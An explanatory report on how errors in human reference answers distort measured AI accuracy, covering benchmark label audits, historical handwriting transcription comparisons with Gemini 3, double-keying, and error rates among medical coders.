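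An evaluator can use the observed score without correction if human error in the reference answers is negligible compared with the system's error. If the reference is wrong on 0.1% of items, a system that errs on 10% appears to err on 10.1%, which hardly matters. But a system that errs on 0.1% appears to err on 0.2%, twice its true rate.

If human error can be estimated, the evaluator can correct for it. This takes two rates, which come from a set of answers whose correctness has been established by adjudication, that is, by a further judge's decision. One is s, the share of correct answers that the checkers accept. The other is f, the share of wrong answers that they accept. The observed share of accepted answers is then s·a + f·(1 − a), which gives:

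a = (observed share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose checkers accept 97% of correct answers (s) and 10% of wrong ones (f), and they accept 90% of a system's answers. The system's accuracy is then (0.90 − 0.10) ÷ (0.97 − 0.10), or about 92%. The yes/no formula is the special case in which s = r and f = 1 − r, where r is the share of reference answers that are correct. If checkers accept wrong answers as often as correct ones, s − f is zero and the system's accuracy can't be calculated from the acceptance rate.

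The correction adds uncertainty because s and f are estimates. In this example, if they come from 200 correct and 50 wrong adjudicated answers, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, even if the checkers check an unlimited number of the system's answers. Only a larger adjudicated set would reduce it. The formula also assumes that checkers are as reliable on this system's answers as they were on the adjudicated ones. That assumption could easily be wrong if a newer system's mistakes are more plausible.

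If the human error rate is unknown, one human judgement per answer generally isn't enough to determine a system's accuracy. Choi and colleagues say the evaluator then needs repeated judgements, adjudication or further assumptions. In their own experiments, they assume that error is negligible and treat the reference answers of MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of academic knowledge, as the truth. However, Land and Bikel list mistakes in those answers among the errors that later benchmarks have inherited.

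### Comparing systems that err less than the reference

When a system makes fewer mistakes than the reference, most of its apparent errors are errors in the reference. If two systems have error rates of 2% and 1%, the reference has an error rate of 5%, and the errors are independent, the systems score 93.2% and 94.1%. The better system makes half as many mistakes, but its apparent error rate is only 13% lower (5.9% against 6.8%). On 1,000 items, it would differ from the reference on about 59, and the reference would be wrong on roughly 50 of those. Reviewing these items to find the system's weaknesses would therefore mostly turn up mistakes in the reference.

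A system that repeats a few more of the reference's errors than another can score higher even if it is less accurate. Suppose the reference is wrong on 50 of 1,000 yes/no items. The better system makes 10 mistakes, none of them shared with the reference, so it differs from the reference on 60 items and scores 94%. The worse system makes 20 mistakes, all of them shared, so it differs on only 30 and scores 97%. One strong system's lead of a point or two over another therefore can't show which is more accurate unless the evaluator knows that the reference is much more accurate than both, or has checked the items on which they differ from it.

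### Audits of the reference answers

Northcutt and colleagues carried out the first broad audit, covering ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a set were wrong. The rate ran from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings. Removing or correcting the errors left the overall ranking of models largely unchanged.

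The figure for ImageNet was about 6%, but it covered only errors that the algorithm had flagged. Experts who reviewed a sample of unflagged images found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total to nearly 20%. In more than half of these cases, two labels applied to the image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses two later relabellings of the same images. Under one, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, and under the other, 15.7%. The two agree only 86% of the time on whether a label is right. So even for one of the most closely studied test sets, r depends on who checks the labels and what they count as an error.

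The share of wrong reference answers can be much higher in tests designed to be hard. Developers often build these tests by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. This keeps the hard items, but also items whose reference answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. In the example above, if 5% of the reference answers in the original set were wrong, filtering with the 99% accurate system would raise that share to about 84%.

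Keeping only the test images that models fail can raise the share of wrong labels. Guo tested 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, and all of them failed 1,892 of its 50,000 test images. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, the kind this filter is meant to find. ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark built this way, has no correct label for 32% of the images it took from ImageNet. Filtering doesn't always raise the error rate, though. In ImageNet-A, where people selected clear images after the filtering, an annotator found wrong labels on about 10%, no more than in ImageNet itself.

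The best-known language model test of this type is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 public questions. Subject experts wrote the questions and tried them on leading models, and only those that the models failed went on to human review (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine and select them. The developers interpreted the models' low scores as evidence of a marked gap between AI and human experts.

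For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, with AI models solving them independently as a cross-check. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected the problem statement, explanation or formatting rather than the answer. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. Using models in the checking could bias the new answers towards those that models tend to produce, although experts made the final decisions.

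*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited six physics tests, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. On that part, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of 202 text questions on every attempt. Physics PhD students reviewed these failures and attributed 86 to a faulty question or reference answer, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model. A faulty question in another of the six tests asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing, yet the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

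After the team removed the 86 questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of that rise came from having fewer questions in the test, since the model solved the equivalent of about 96 out of 202 before and 91 out of 116 afterwards. The team reviewed only questions that the model had failed. Any faulty question on which the model happened to match the reference answer stayed in the test, so 78.7% may be somewhat too high.

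The audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, avoids this problem because experts reviewed every question, regardless of the model's answers. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% before the audit to 87.2% after it, with the same grading method. This is better evidence that faulty reference materials had hidden much of the model's ability.

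The audits are less clear about how wrong reference answers affect rankings. Correcting the answers for the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard moved the top ten models by no more than two places. On a physics test called PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of three models to first, but the main fault was an automatic grader that rejected correct formulas written in a different form. The team had also removed faulty questions only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed them, which favours it over the other two models.

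Experts wrote and approved the questions in these tests, so the share of faulty questions is a kind of human error rate. But it differs from the rate at which experts err when writing physics questions, because the filter removed questions that models could answer and kept the faulty ones.

Auditors also make mistakes. Across four of the physics tests, two reviewers independently classified 196 of the model's failures and disagreed on 56 of them (29%). If each failure has one correct classification, at least one reviewer was wrong in each disagreement, so at least 14% of their classifications were wrong. A third reviewer settled the disagreements, but nobody rechecked the failures the first two had agreed on. All the reviewers also saw an AI-generated preliminary review, which could have led two of them to the same mistake.

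Land and Bikel's method finds suspicious reference answers without human reviewers. They collected the responses of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks and looked for items where stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the reference. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, combined the opinions of several strong models and judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong reference answer. If strong models share a misconception, this method would flag a correct reference answer as wrong, and GPT-5.4's check would probably make the same mistake.

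## Transcribing archival documents

Archives hold far more handwriting than anyone has transcribed, and nobody can search the text of a letter or court record until it is transcribed. The usual measure of accuracy is the character error rate (CER), which works like the word error rate but counts characters instead of words. One wrong character makes a whole word wrong, so the word error rate on the same text is usually two to four times the CER.

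### The Gemini 3 claim

In November 2025 Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, announced that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had solved the transcription of English handwriting and reached "expert human levels of performance". The post, *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, appeared in his newsletter, Generative History. He and Lianne Leddy had tested the model ten times on a set of 50 documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, about 10,000 words long. The character error rate (CER) was 1.67% when every difference from the reference text counted as an error. Humphries considered 76% of the errors trivial or debatable because they involved punctuation, capital letters, formatting, or ambiguous or illegible text. Without them, the CER was 0.69%.

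*Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024) measures model performance fairly well. The team used documents it had assembled for earlier tests. They are letters, memoranda, diary entries and legal papers in 33 hands, and some are blurry or badly lit photographs. As far as the team knows, the documents have never been online, so the models probably didn't see them in training.

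The reference text may itself contain errors, because the team made it by correcting a draft from Transkribus, a widely used program for reading handwriting, and people who correct a draft can overlook some of its mistakes. Gemini's correct readings of those passages then count as errors. Two such mistakes per 1,000 characters would hardly matter for a system with a CER of 7%, but they could account for nearly a third of a CER of 0.69%.

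The test had no human baseline. Instead, Humphries and colleagues compared the model with human figures from other work. A baseline would not have cost much. They put professional transcription at $6 to $12 a page, so a professional transcript of all 50 pages would have cost $300 to $600. A student assistant, at their estimate of five to seven pages a day, would have needed seven to ten days.

### Typists and guarantees

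The human figures have changed from one publication to the next. The most recent figure is in Generative History's 2026 follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*.

| Publication | Human error rate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Humphries and colleagues, 2024 | 4% to 10% of words | Transcribing speech |
| | about 10% | Copying data from patients' records |
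| | 1% of words | Guarantee by transcription services |
| Generative History, 2025 | 0.95% of characters | Experienced typists copying typed text |
| | 3.2% of characters | Novice typists copying typed text |
| | 12% to 21% of characters | Students copying typed text |
| Generative History, 2026 | 1% of characters | Guarantee by transcription services, for legible text |

All of these figures are borrowed or guaranteed. The typing figures in the 2025 post matter most, because the claim of expert performance depends on them. But a typist copying a typed page only has to press the right keys, while someone transcribing a manuscript must also work out what the letters are.

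Humphries acknowledges this but argues that it strengthens his case, because experienced typists who get 0.95% of characters wrong on typed text must do worse on handwriting. The typing figures would then be a floor for human error. This is plausible for one person working at the same speed and with the same care, but less convincing for human transcription in general, because an archive can have a transcript proofread or have two people type it. Error rates also depend heavily on conditions, and the students in the table made more errors on typed text than experts have made on difficult handwriting.

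Even a true floor on human error wouldn't show whether Gemini is more accurate than expert transcribers. Gemini's strict CER of 1.67% is above the experienced typists' average, though within their range of 0.4% to 1.9%. Expert transcribers' error rate on these 50 pages could be 1.2%, which would make Gemini less accurate than they are, or 3%, which would make it more accurate, and both rates are above the floor. Humphries likens the strict result to the work of an early-career typist.

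Only the 0.69% is lower than the experienced typists' average of 0.95%, and Humphries describes the exclusions, such as capitals and punctuation, only for the model's errors. Removing 27% of the typists' errors would be enough to bring their average down to 0.69%. The real reduction might be smaller, since typed text has few ambiguous or illegible letters and, according to the post, 68% of typists' errors are mechanical slips such as hitting a neighbouring key. But without a count of the typists' errors that the same exclusions would remove, the 0.69% can't be compared with a human rate.

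In 2024 Humphries and colleagues wrote that professional services guarantee 99% accuracy, meaning one wrong word in 100. But in the 2026 post, the guarantee is a CER of 1%, meaning one wrong character in 100, which is a much weaker promise. With the exclusions, Gemini meets the 1% limit if it applies to characters (0.69%) but not if it applies to words (1.33%). Without the exclusions, it misses both. The services also promise this accuracy only for clear images and legible writing, so the guarantee might not cover some of the test pages.

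### What counts as an error

Suppose a fur trader's receipt reads "Recd. of Jno. Smith 40 furrs". One transcriber types "Received of John Smith 40 furs". Another copies the abbreviations and spelling exactly but reads the number as 46. If the reference follows the original letter for letter, the first transcriber has made nine errors in 28 characters, a character error rate (CER) of 32%, without misreading anything. The second has a CER of 3.6%, although their transcript gives the wrong number of furs. If the project instead required transcribers to expand abbreviations and modernise spelling, the first transcript would have no errors.

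Historians have no common rules for transcription. Humphries and colleagues note that editors differ on whether to modernise spelling, capitals and punctuation, write out abbreviations, or supply missing letters. For a partly illegible word, "pow[er]", "pow" and "[illegible]" are all defensible, but a scoring program marks only the version in the reference transcription as correct.

People break such rules without noticing. *Classifying the Mistakes We Make When We Transcribe* (Brumfield, 2021) draws on the study of ancient scribes to list ways copyists go wrong. Copyists silently modernise old spellings, misinterpret unfamiliar abbreviation signs, and skip from one line to a similar one further down. Brumfield, who runs the transcription platform FromThePage, also points out that some differences between transcripts are differences of interpretation, not errors.

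FromThePage's *How Do You Know Whether AI Is "Good Enough"?* (2025) reports that many differences between Gemini 3's transcript of a letter and the human one were choices, such as how many dashes to use for a crossed-out word. Excluding such differences is therefore reasonable if the evaluator chooses the exclusions in advance and applies them to everyone.

Humphries's list of excluded errors has varied. In 2024 it covered capitals, punctuation and corrected historical spellings, such as "employed" for "employ'd". In 2025 it covered capitals, punctuation, formatting, and ambiguous or illegible text. The 2026 post describes the same 0.69% as excluding only capitals and punctuation, and it counts modernised spellings and illegible passages as errors. Anyone scoring people in the same way would first have to find out which version of the list produced the 0.69%.

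FromThePage also recommends Humphries's thresholds for deciding how far to trust a transcript. He describes a CER of 1% as about one error per sentence, and 0.5% as one or two wrong characters per page. These descriptions can't both be right, since halving the error rate should give about one error every two sentences. His test documents average 200 words, or somewhat over 1,000 characters, so a CER of 0.5% would mean five or six wrong characters in each document.

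### Double-keyed print

The lowest human error rates for historical texts come from double-keying. Two people type the same text independently, and differences between their versions show where at least one of them made a mistake. If each typist gets 1% of characters wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one character in 10,000. The comparison misses only the errors where both typed the same wrong character.

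Companies that offer double-keying advertise accuracy of 99.95% to 99.98%, usually based on small samples. Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken (2013) tested this in *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying*, using the German Text Archive, a collection of historical printed works. Twenty-two proofreaders compared 7,208 pages from 170 books with images of the originals. They found 830 transcription errors in 9.9 million characters. Some errors affected several characters, so 91 characters per million were wrong, an accuracy of 99.9909%.

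Proofreaders also miss things, and Haaf and colleagues give no estimate of how many errors theirs missed. The typists' most frequent mistakes were confusions between similar letters, such as u and n, or f and the old long s (ſ). A proofreader who knows which word to expect can easily read past those. The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 91 per million, but there is some room for error. An accuracy of 99.95% allows 500 wrong characters per million, so the typists failed to reach it only if the proofreaders caught fewer than about 18% of the errors, which is unlikely. An accuracy of 99.98% allows 200, so they failed to reach it if the proofreaders caught fewer than about 46%. (Two proofreaders checking the same pages independently would have made it possible to estimate the misses.)

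A careful process with two typists can be far more accurate than one typist, at least on print. The experienced typists' error rate of 0.95% is about 100 times the rate that Haaf and colleagues measured, which undermines the idea that copy typing sets a lower limit on human error.

Error rates for print can't be assumed to hold for handwriting. A printed n looks much the same every time, so a typist can copy it without understanding the text. Most of the archive's typists were not native speakers of German. In handwriting, n and u may look identical, and the transcriber has to choose between them from context. Two people who read the same ambiguous letter may well make the same wrong guess, and then comparing their transcriptions won't reveal the error. Even within print, error rates varied widely. Books from 1780 to 1799 had 281 wrong characters per million, compared with 24 for books from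 1840 to 1859. Haaf and colleagues suggest that the older prints were in worse condition and had more ornate type. The typists also had written guidelines and marked-up examples for each book, which probably helped.

### Amateurs and experts reading handwriting

Few researchers have directly measured how accurately people transcribe historical handwriting. *Comparing human and machine performances in transcribing 18th century handwritten Venetian script* (2018) did so with tax records from the Venetian State Archives. Paid Italian speakers transcribed 2,317 short pieces of text, mostly names of people and places. The researchers scored these transcriptions the same way as their software's, so the results are a proper human baseline. Ares Oliveira (2018) explained when presenting the study that the researchers kept only the 36 transcribers who passed their accuracy checks.

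| Character error rate (%) | Transcribers' average | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Everything counted | 13.28 | 8.04 |
| Capitals and punctuation ignored | 10.47 | 7.18 |

The exclusions cut the transcribers' error rate by 21% and the software's by 11%, so the software's lead fell from 5.2 percentage points to 3.3. Applying them only to the software would have increased its lead to 6.1 points, so the measured lead can depend heavily on whether the exclusions are applied to both sides. They might have a different effect in Humphries's test, because Gemini makes different kinds of errors from this older software.

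The software had another advantage over the amateurs. Trained archivists wrote the reference transcriptions, and the researchers trained the software on more than 20,000 other pieces transcribed by those archivists. It could therefore learn their conventions, while the amateurs had only brief instructions. The paper concludes that the software was better than the average amateur but not yet as good as the experts. The comparison with the experts isn't a measurement, because the archivists' own transcriptions were the reference, which automatically gives them an error rate of zero.

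In *Between the Lines* (Yang, 2025), three specialists transcribed 50 pages (12,847 characters) from the notebooks of Lin Yutang, a 20th-century writer who switched between Chinese and English, often within a line.

| Transcriber | CER | Median time per page |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in Lin Yutang | 2.14% | 22.3 minutes |
| Specialist in old handwriting | 3.28% | 18.7 minutes |
| Digital humanities scholar | 4.11% | 14.9 minutes |

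The human transcribers' average error rate was 3.18%, compared with 17.84% for three handwriting recognition systems. The most accurate transcriber was also the slowest and knew the writer's invented words, such as "Christo-Confucian", so the study can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of taking more time.

The main weakness is the reference text. Yang explains in the limitations section that the transcribers themselves agreed on it and the research team verified it. Any mistake that all three transcribers made could therefore have been treated as correct. Yang acknowledges the risk of circularity but considers it smaller because the transcribers agreed closely with one another. But shared mistakes would also produce high agreement. The experts' true error rates are probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

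The published averages also seem inconsistent. The experts' average CER was 5.67% in passages near a switch of language, which made up about 38% of the text, and at least 2.40% in every other kind of passage. A simple weighted average would therefore be at least 3.6%, not the published 3.18%. Yang may have averaged differently, but the paper doesn't explain how.

Yang's results still offer some support for Humphries's reply. On the English-only passages, the experts' average CER was 2.40%, which is two and a half times the experienced typists' rate on typed text and higher than Gemini's strict 1.67%. But Yang's pages come from another writer's notebooks in another century, and they may be harder or easier to transcribe than Humphries's. Using 2.40% as the human error rate for Humphries's documents would replace one borrowed figure with another, although the new one does come from handwriting.

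Yang also classified the experts' errors, which allows a rough estimate of how exclusions would change their error rate. Of 1,306 errors, 294 concerned punctuation or formatting, and another 430 were in a category made up mostly of decisions to standardise Lin's unusual spelling or punctuation. If these errors, 55% of the total, were about as long as the rest, excluding them would reduce the experts' average CER from 3.18% to about 1.4%. Humphries's exclusions reduced Gemini's CER by a similar proportion, 59%. Comparing Gemini's 0.69% after exclusions with the experts' full 3.18% would therefore greatly overstate its advantage.

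### Records that two people transcribed

Volunteers have typed the names and dates from millions of historical records into searchable indexes. Some projects give each record to two people, and how often the two agree can be used to set a minimum on the human error rate.

*Mistakes We Make* (Brumfield and Dougan, 2022) describes how the Missouri State Archives transcribes death certificates. Two volunteers fill in the same form without seeing each other's answers. If the forms match, the record is finished. If not, a third volunteer fills it in, and if that answer matches neither of the others, a staff member decides. The first two volunteers agree on every field for about 65% of certificates.

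Brumfield and Dougan estimate that if only one volunteer had typed each certificate, about one in six would contain a mistake. This figure is closer to a minimum, since by the halving rule the volunteers must on average get at least 17.5% of certificates wrong. The minimum error rate per field is only about 0.8%, because the form has 21 fields and one wrong field is enough to cause a disagreement. If a vendor truthfully said that its software gets 98% of fields right, a reader who had seen only the one-in-six figure might think the software was much more accurate than the volunteers, when it could well be less accurate.

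The matching forms may contain mistakes too. Brumfield examined 1,000 errors from the 1970 certificates, but he drew them from forms that the system had flagged. One common cause was that the form asked for the surviving spouse in a different position from the certificate, so volunteers often missed it. If both volunteers leave the same field blank, their forms match and nobody reviews them. In a few cases, Brumfield decided that the consensus was wrong and the supposed error was right.

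FamilySearch, a large genealogical organisation, once used a similar system. In a 2021 FamilySearch forum discussion, *Where do I find accuracy of indexing projects*, a volunteer recalls that batches went straight to publication if two indexers agreed, and otherwise to an arbitrator. Such arbitration records could provide a great deal of evidence about human error, but Brumfield wrote in 2021 that nobody running an online transcription platform had published an analysis of such mistakes.

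Genea-Musings (2012), a genealogy blog, compared the FamilySearch and Ancestry indexes of the 1940 US census and calculated an error rate of about 12% for FamilySearch. This is weak evidence because it is one amateur genealogist's own count. The blog also mentions mistakes by the people who gave the information and by the census takers who wrote it down. An indexer who copies a misspelled name exactly has made no transcription error, but a descendant searching for the correct name won't find the record.

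In *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues compared volunteers' transcriptions of 19 pages of letters by American opponents of slavery with an expert's. The volunteers worked on Zooniverse, a platform for online research projects, and software combined several people's versions of each line. The researchers ignored capitalization and removed tags. Leaving out an underlining tag would otherwise have counted as 11 character errors. For the five pages with published figures, the combined transcripts of volunteers who worked independently had character error rates of 2.3% to 13.7%.

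Not all of these errors are misreadings. On one page with small print, the software merged several lines into nonsense in both the volunteers' and the expert's transcriptions. On another difficult page, many volunteers working alone skipped the cramped lines at the bottom. A second group of volunteers could see earlier transcriptions, and their combined versions were closer to the expert's on 14 of the 19 pages. When they opened the earlier versions of a line, they submitted one unchanged about 80% of the time. This may well produce a better transcript, but the volunteers are no longer agreeing independently.

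A reference transcription can come from generated data instead of people. CompGen's *Experiment zu double keying* describes a test in which the German genealogical society asked volunteers to transcribe a page that a computer had generated from known data, in the style of a 1916 list of German internees in Switzerland. Because the organisers know what the page contains, they can measure every error, including those that two volunteers share. The announcement has no results yet, and a generated page leaves out the damage and unclear writing that make real documents hard to transcribe.

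### Checking one model against another

In his 2026 post, Humphries applied the principle of double-keying to AI. He compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcript of the same 50 documents with transcripts by two other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Wherever either differed from Gemini 3 Pro's, a person checked the word against the image.

Gemini 3 Pro's transcript had 139 wrong words out of about 10,000, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The comparison flagged 374 differences, about seven per page, and 106 of them were real errors. The reviewer had to check only 4% of the text to find 76% of the errors.

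| | CER | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, everything counted | 1.67% | 4.42% |
| After the check, everything counted | 1.25% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with exclusions | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| After the check, with exclusions | 0.23% | 0.33% |

With the exclusions, this is a large improvement, and the resulting word error rate is well below one word in 100, the stricter version of the services' guarantee. Humphries also writes that the corrected transcript equals an expert's even by the strictest standards. His own figures for human error don't support this, since 1.25% is above both the experienced typists' 0.95% and the guaranteed 1%.

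The other 33 errors were words that all three models misread in the same way. Humphries chose models from different families because he expected them to make different errors, and they mostly did. But chance would produce far fewer than 33 shared errors. If another model misread 2% of words independently of Gemini 3 Pro, it would misread only about three of the 139 words, and it would rarely produce the same wrong reading.

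About a third of the shared errors were modernised spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had "Mooss". Another third involved page numbers and damaged passages, where the difference was often in how to represent the gap. The rest included three misread dates or numbers. Humphries considers none of the 33 errors serious enough to change a text's meaning. That may be true of these documents, but a wrong year would matter to someone reconstructing a sequence of events, and comparing the three models' transcriptions would not reveal it if they all agreed.

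Humphries could count the shared errors only because he had a reference transcription. Without one, a historian using the same method on a new collection wouldn't know how many errors remained in the unflagged words. The 76% comes from one set of English documents and one combination of models, and it could be lower for handwriting that is difficult for all the models. The corrected error rates also assume that the reviewer settled all 374 flagged words correctly, despite the difficult handwriting, and the post gives no error rate for the reviewer.

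## Medical coding and clinical notes

After a patient leaves hospital, a medical coder reads the record and translates the doctors' diagnoses into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes. Insurers and governments use the codes to decide what to pay the hospital, and researchers use them to count diseases. In the tenth revision, ICD-10, the first three characters of a code give a category and further characters narrow it down. For example, R07 covers pain in the throat and chest, R07.3 is other chest pain, and R07.4 is unspecified chest pain. The coder also picks a main diagnosis, usually the condition that caused the admission, and lists the others as secondary. In many countries, software then uses the codes to place the stay in a diagnosis-related group (DRG), which has a set price.

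Researchers have measured medical coders' error rates far more often than those of people who transcribe old handwriting, but the results vary widely. In *Measuring Diagnoses*, O'Malley, Cook and colleagues (2005) report error rates of 20% to 80% in studies from the 1970s and 0% to 70% in studies from the 1990s. They attribute most of the spread to differences in method, such as which conditions were studied and how many digits of the code had to match. Any comparison between an AI system and human coders therefore depends heavily on which study the human error rate comes from.

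### Errors in the record and errors by the coder

O'Malley and colleagues follow a hospital stay from admission to the final codes and list what can go wrong at each step. The patient may not mention a symptom, or the doctor may not ask about it. Tests may also be unable to establish the diagnosis. When they wrote, for example, no blood test or scan could confirm a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain), and doctors agreed on that diagnosis only 57% of the time, with a kappa just over 0.40.

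The doctor then has to write the diagnosis down. One doctor may call a stroke an "intracerebral hemorrhage" and another may call it a "cerebrovascular accident". Both are technically correct, but in ICD-9, the previous revision, they lead to different codes. Doctors also leave things out. In a 1985 study of 1,829 records from US veterans' hospitals, omissions made up over 40% of the physicians' errors.

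The coder starts work only then, sometimes before the record is complete. Coders can miss a diagnosis in a long record, choose a general code where the record supports a specific one, or list the conditions in the wrong order. A novice may enter kidney failure and high blood pressure separately when a single code covers both. Some errors are deliberate. Coding a urinary tract infection as septicaemia, a much more serious condition, raised the payment by more than $2,000. Finally, a physician confirms the codes, perhaps without reading them closely.

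Suppose a doctor mistakes heart failure for pneumonia and writes "pneumonia" in the record. A coder who enters the code for pneumonia has done the job correctly, because coders work from what doctors document. The code matches the record but not the patient's disease, so a human error rate for coders has to specify which of the two it is measured against. O'Malley and colleagues consider a physician's reading of the record a usable standard for the coder's work, but say no such standard exists for the diagnosis itself.

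In *Coding reliability and agreement of international classification of disease, 10th revision (ICD-10)*, Peng, Eastwood and colleagues cite research in which ICD-10 codes identified only 7.5% of the patients with low blood sodium and 15% of those with high potassium. Most of the missing codes may not be coders' mistakes, since coders don't code an abnormal laboratory result unless a doctor records it as a diagnosis.

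Varying what the coder can see is one way to separate the sources of error. *The impact of three discharge coding methods on the accuracy* (2018) compared coding from the discharge summary alone, from the summary with the full case notes, and from the summary with a doctor's help. If the full notes improve the codes, the summary was missing information, and if the doctor's help improves them, the coder may have misunderstood the summary.

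### What happens when someone codes the record again

In most studies of coders, a second person codes the same records and researchers count how often the codes match. Peng and colleagues did this for the main diagnosis in 1,636 visits to 11 emergency departments in Alberta, Canada. The hospital's coder and the auditor chose the same three-character category for 86.5% of visits and the same four-character code for 82.2%. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was almost the same (0.86 and 0.82) because with so many codes, two people rarely pick the same one by chance.

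In *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* (2010), two official coding offices each coded the same 372 death certificates. They agreed on the three-character category for 56% of them and on the chapter, a broad group such as diseases of the circulatory system, for 78.2%. In *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding*, an independent senior coder re-coded records from a Malaysian teaching hospital and found an error in the main diagnosis code for about half the patients.

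| Records | What had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta emergency visits | First three characters, main diagnosis | 86.5% |
| | First four characters, main diagnosis | 82.2% |
| German death certificates | Chapter | 78.2% |
| | First three characters | 56% |
| Malaysian hospital stays | Main diagnosis code | 50.2% |
| | Secondary diagnosis codes | 18.7% |

If each visit has one correct four-character code, 82.2% agreement between hospital coders and auditors means their average accuracy is at most 91.1%, by the halving rule. The coders could still be 95% accurate, but only if the auditors were wrong on at least 12.8% of visits.

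That isn't impossible, because eight of the ten auditors were students. Experienced coordinators checked the students' codes, and one coordinator audited all the records from Calgary alone. Agreement on four characters was 91.1% in Calgary and 68.6% in Edmonton, where students did the first audit. The gap might reflect worse coding in Edmonton's hospitals, worse auditing, or both. (The paper reports that an experienced coder tended to side with the students, which counts somewhat against the auditing explanation.)

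Many of the disagreements were also minor. A nurse and a coding specialist sorted them into categories. In 23.6%, the two coders had used different codes for the same condition, such as R07.3 and R07.4 for chest pain. In another 20.9%, the conditions were similar, often with one code more specific than the other. Only 16.5% involved completely different conditions. A researcher counting heart attacks would worry about that last group and could ignore most of the first, but someone checking an AI vendor's claim of "exact code accuracy" would have to count every disagreement.

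In the Malaysian figures, 81.3% of cases had errors in secondary diagnoses and 49.8% had errors in the main diagnosis. These are percentages of patients, and a patient can have many secondary diagnoses, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that secondary diagnoses are harder to code. If a coder gets 10% of secondary codes wrong and each patient has eight, 57% of patients will have at least one wrong code. When errors are counted per code, the main diagnosis can have the higher error rate. *Assessing ICD Data Quality and Its Impact on DRG Payments* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) cites a Chinese evaluation with a median error rate of 12.9% for all diagnoses together and 24.7% for the main diagnosis.

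The main diagnosis may have the higher rate because the coder has to identify the patient's conditions and also decide which was chiefly responsible for the stay. According to Peng and colleagues, agreement on the main diagnosis in Canadian hospital admissions was about 77% at three characters, but 85.4% if the role assigned to the diagnosis was ignored, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about which condition was the main one.

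Zhang and colleagues compared the error rates of doctors and professional coders on the same records at a Chinese hospital for women and children, where doctors enter the first codes and coders revise them. Two specialists with at least ten years' experience reviewed 350 records without knowing who had coded them. Depending on the department, the doctors had errors in 40.3% to 65.1% of the coded items and the coders in 12.2% to 23.6%. An AI system with errors in 30% of items would be better than the doctors and worse than the coders, and a vendor could call either group's error rate "human performance".

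A modest error rate for codes can also lead to a much higher one for payments. The coders' records fell in the same payment group as the specialists' for 33.3% to 83.5% of patients, depending on the department. Based on the coders' records, the hospital would have received too much money for 26.1% of patients in obstetrics and too little for 64.6% in the newborn department.

### Where the 95% target comes from

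American coding departments commonly expect their coders to be 95% accurate. TTUHSC El Paso's *Coding Accuracy Audit*, the policy of a Texas medical school, requires this figure and calls it "consistent with industry standards". Nym's *Autonomous coding defining and measuring accuracy*, from a company that sells automatic coding, attributes the threshold to the two main American associations of coding professionals. Neither document cites a measurement of how accurate coders actually are.

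The target may come from a rule about fraud. In Bassett's *Error Reports*, a trade article on coding audits, the consultant Jacqueline Thelian links it to the Office of Inspector General (OIG), which investigates fraud in US government health programmes. She says the office considers an error rate of 5% or lower acceptable. A 5% threshold does appear in OIG's *Summary of New CIA Claims Review Procedures* (2001). A CIA is a corporate integrity agreement, which healthcare companies typically sign when they settle a fraud case.

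Under the rule, someone reviews 50 randomly selected government-paid claims each year. If the company was overpaid by less than 5% in total on those claims, it returns the overpayment and needs no further audit that year. If the overpayment was 5% or more, an outside reviewer normally has to examine a larger sample.

This 5% is a net share of money, which normally means that underpayments cancel out overpayments. Suppose the 50 claims are worth $1,000 each. If coders overcharge by $300 on ten claims and undercharge by $300 on another ten, 40% of the claims are wrong but the net error rate is zero. If 47 claims are perfect and the company was owed nothing for the other three, the net error rate is 6% and the company fails. The threshold determines when the government looks more closely, but it doesn't measure how often coders make mistakes.

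The target also has no fixed meaning inside a coding department. ICD10monitor's *Intrigued by Coding Accuracy*, by a former president of one of the associations, describes two ways to calculate accuracy. One divides the coder's correct codes by the number of codes the reviewer considers correct. The other divides correct cases by total cases. If a coder has a 95% chance of getting each code right, independently of the others, about 60% of records with ten codes would be entirely correct. If a "correct case" is one assigned to the right payment group, a coder can score 100% despite wrong codes, as long as the errors don't change the payment.

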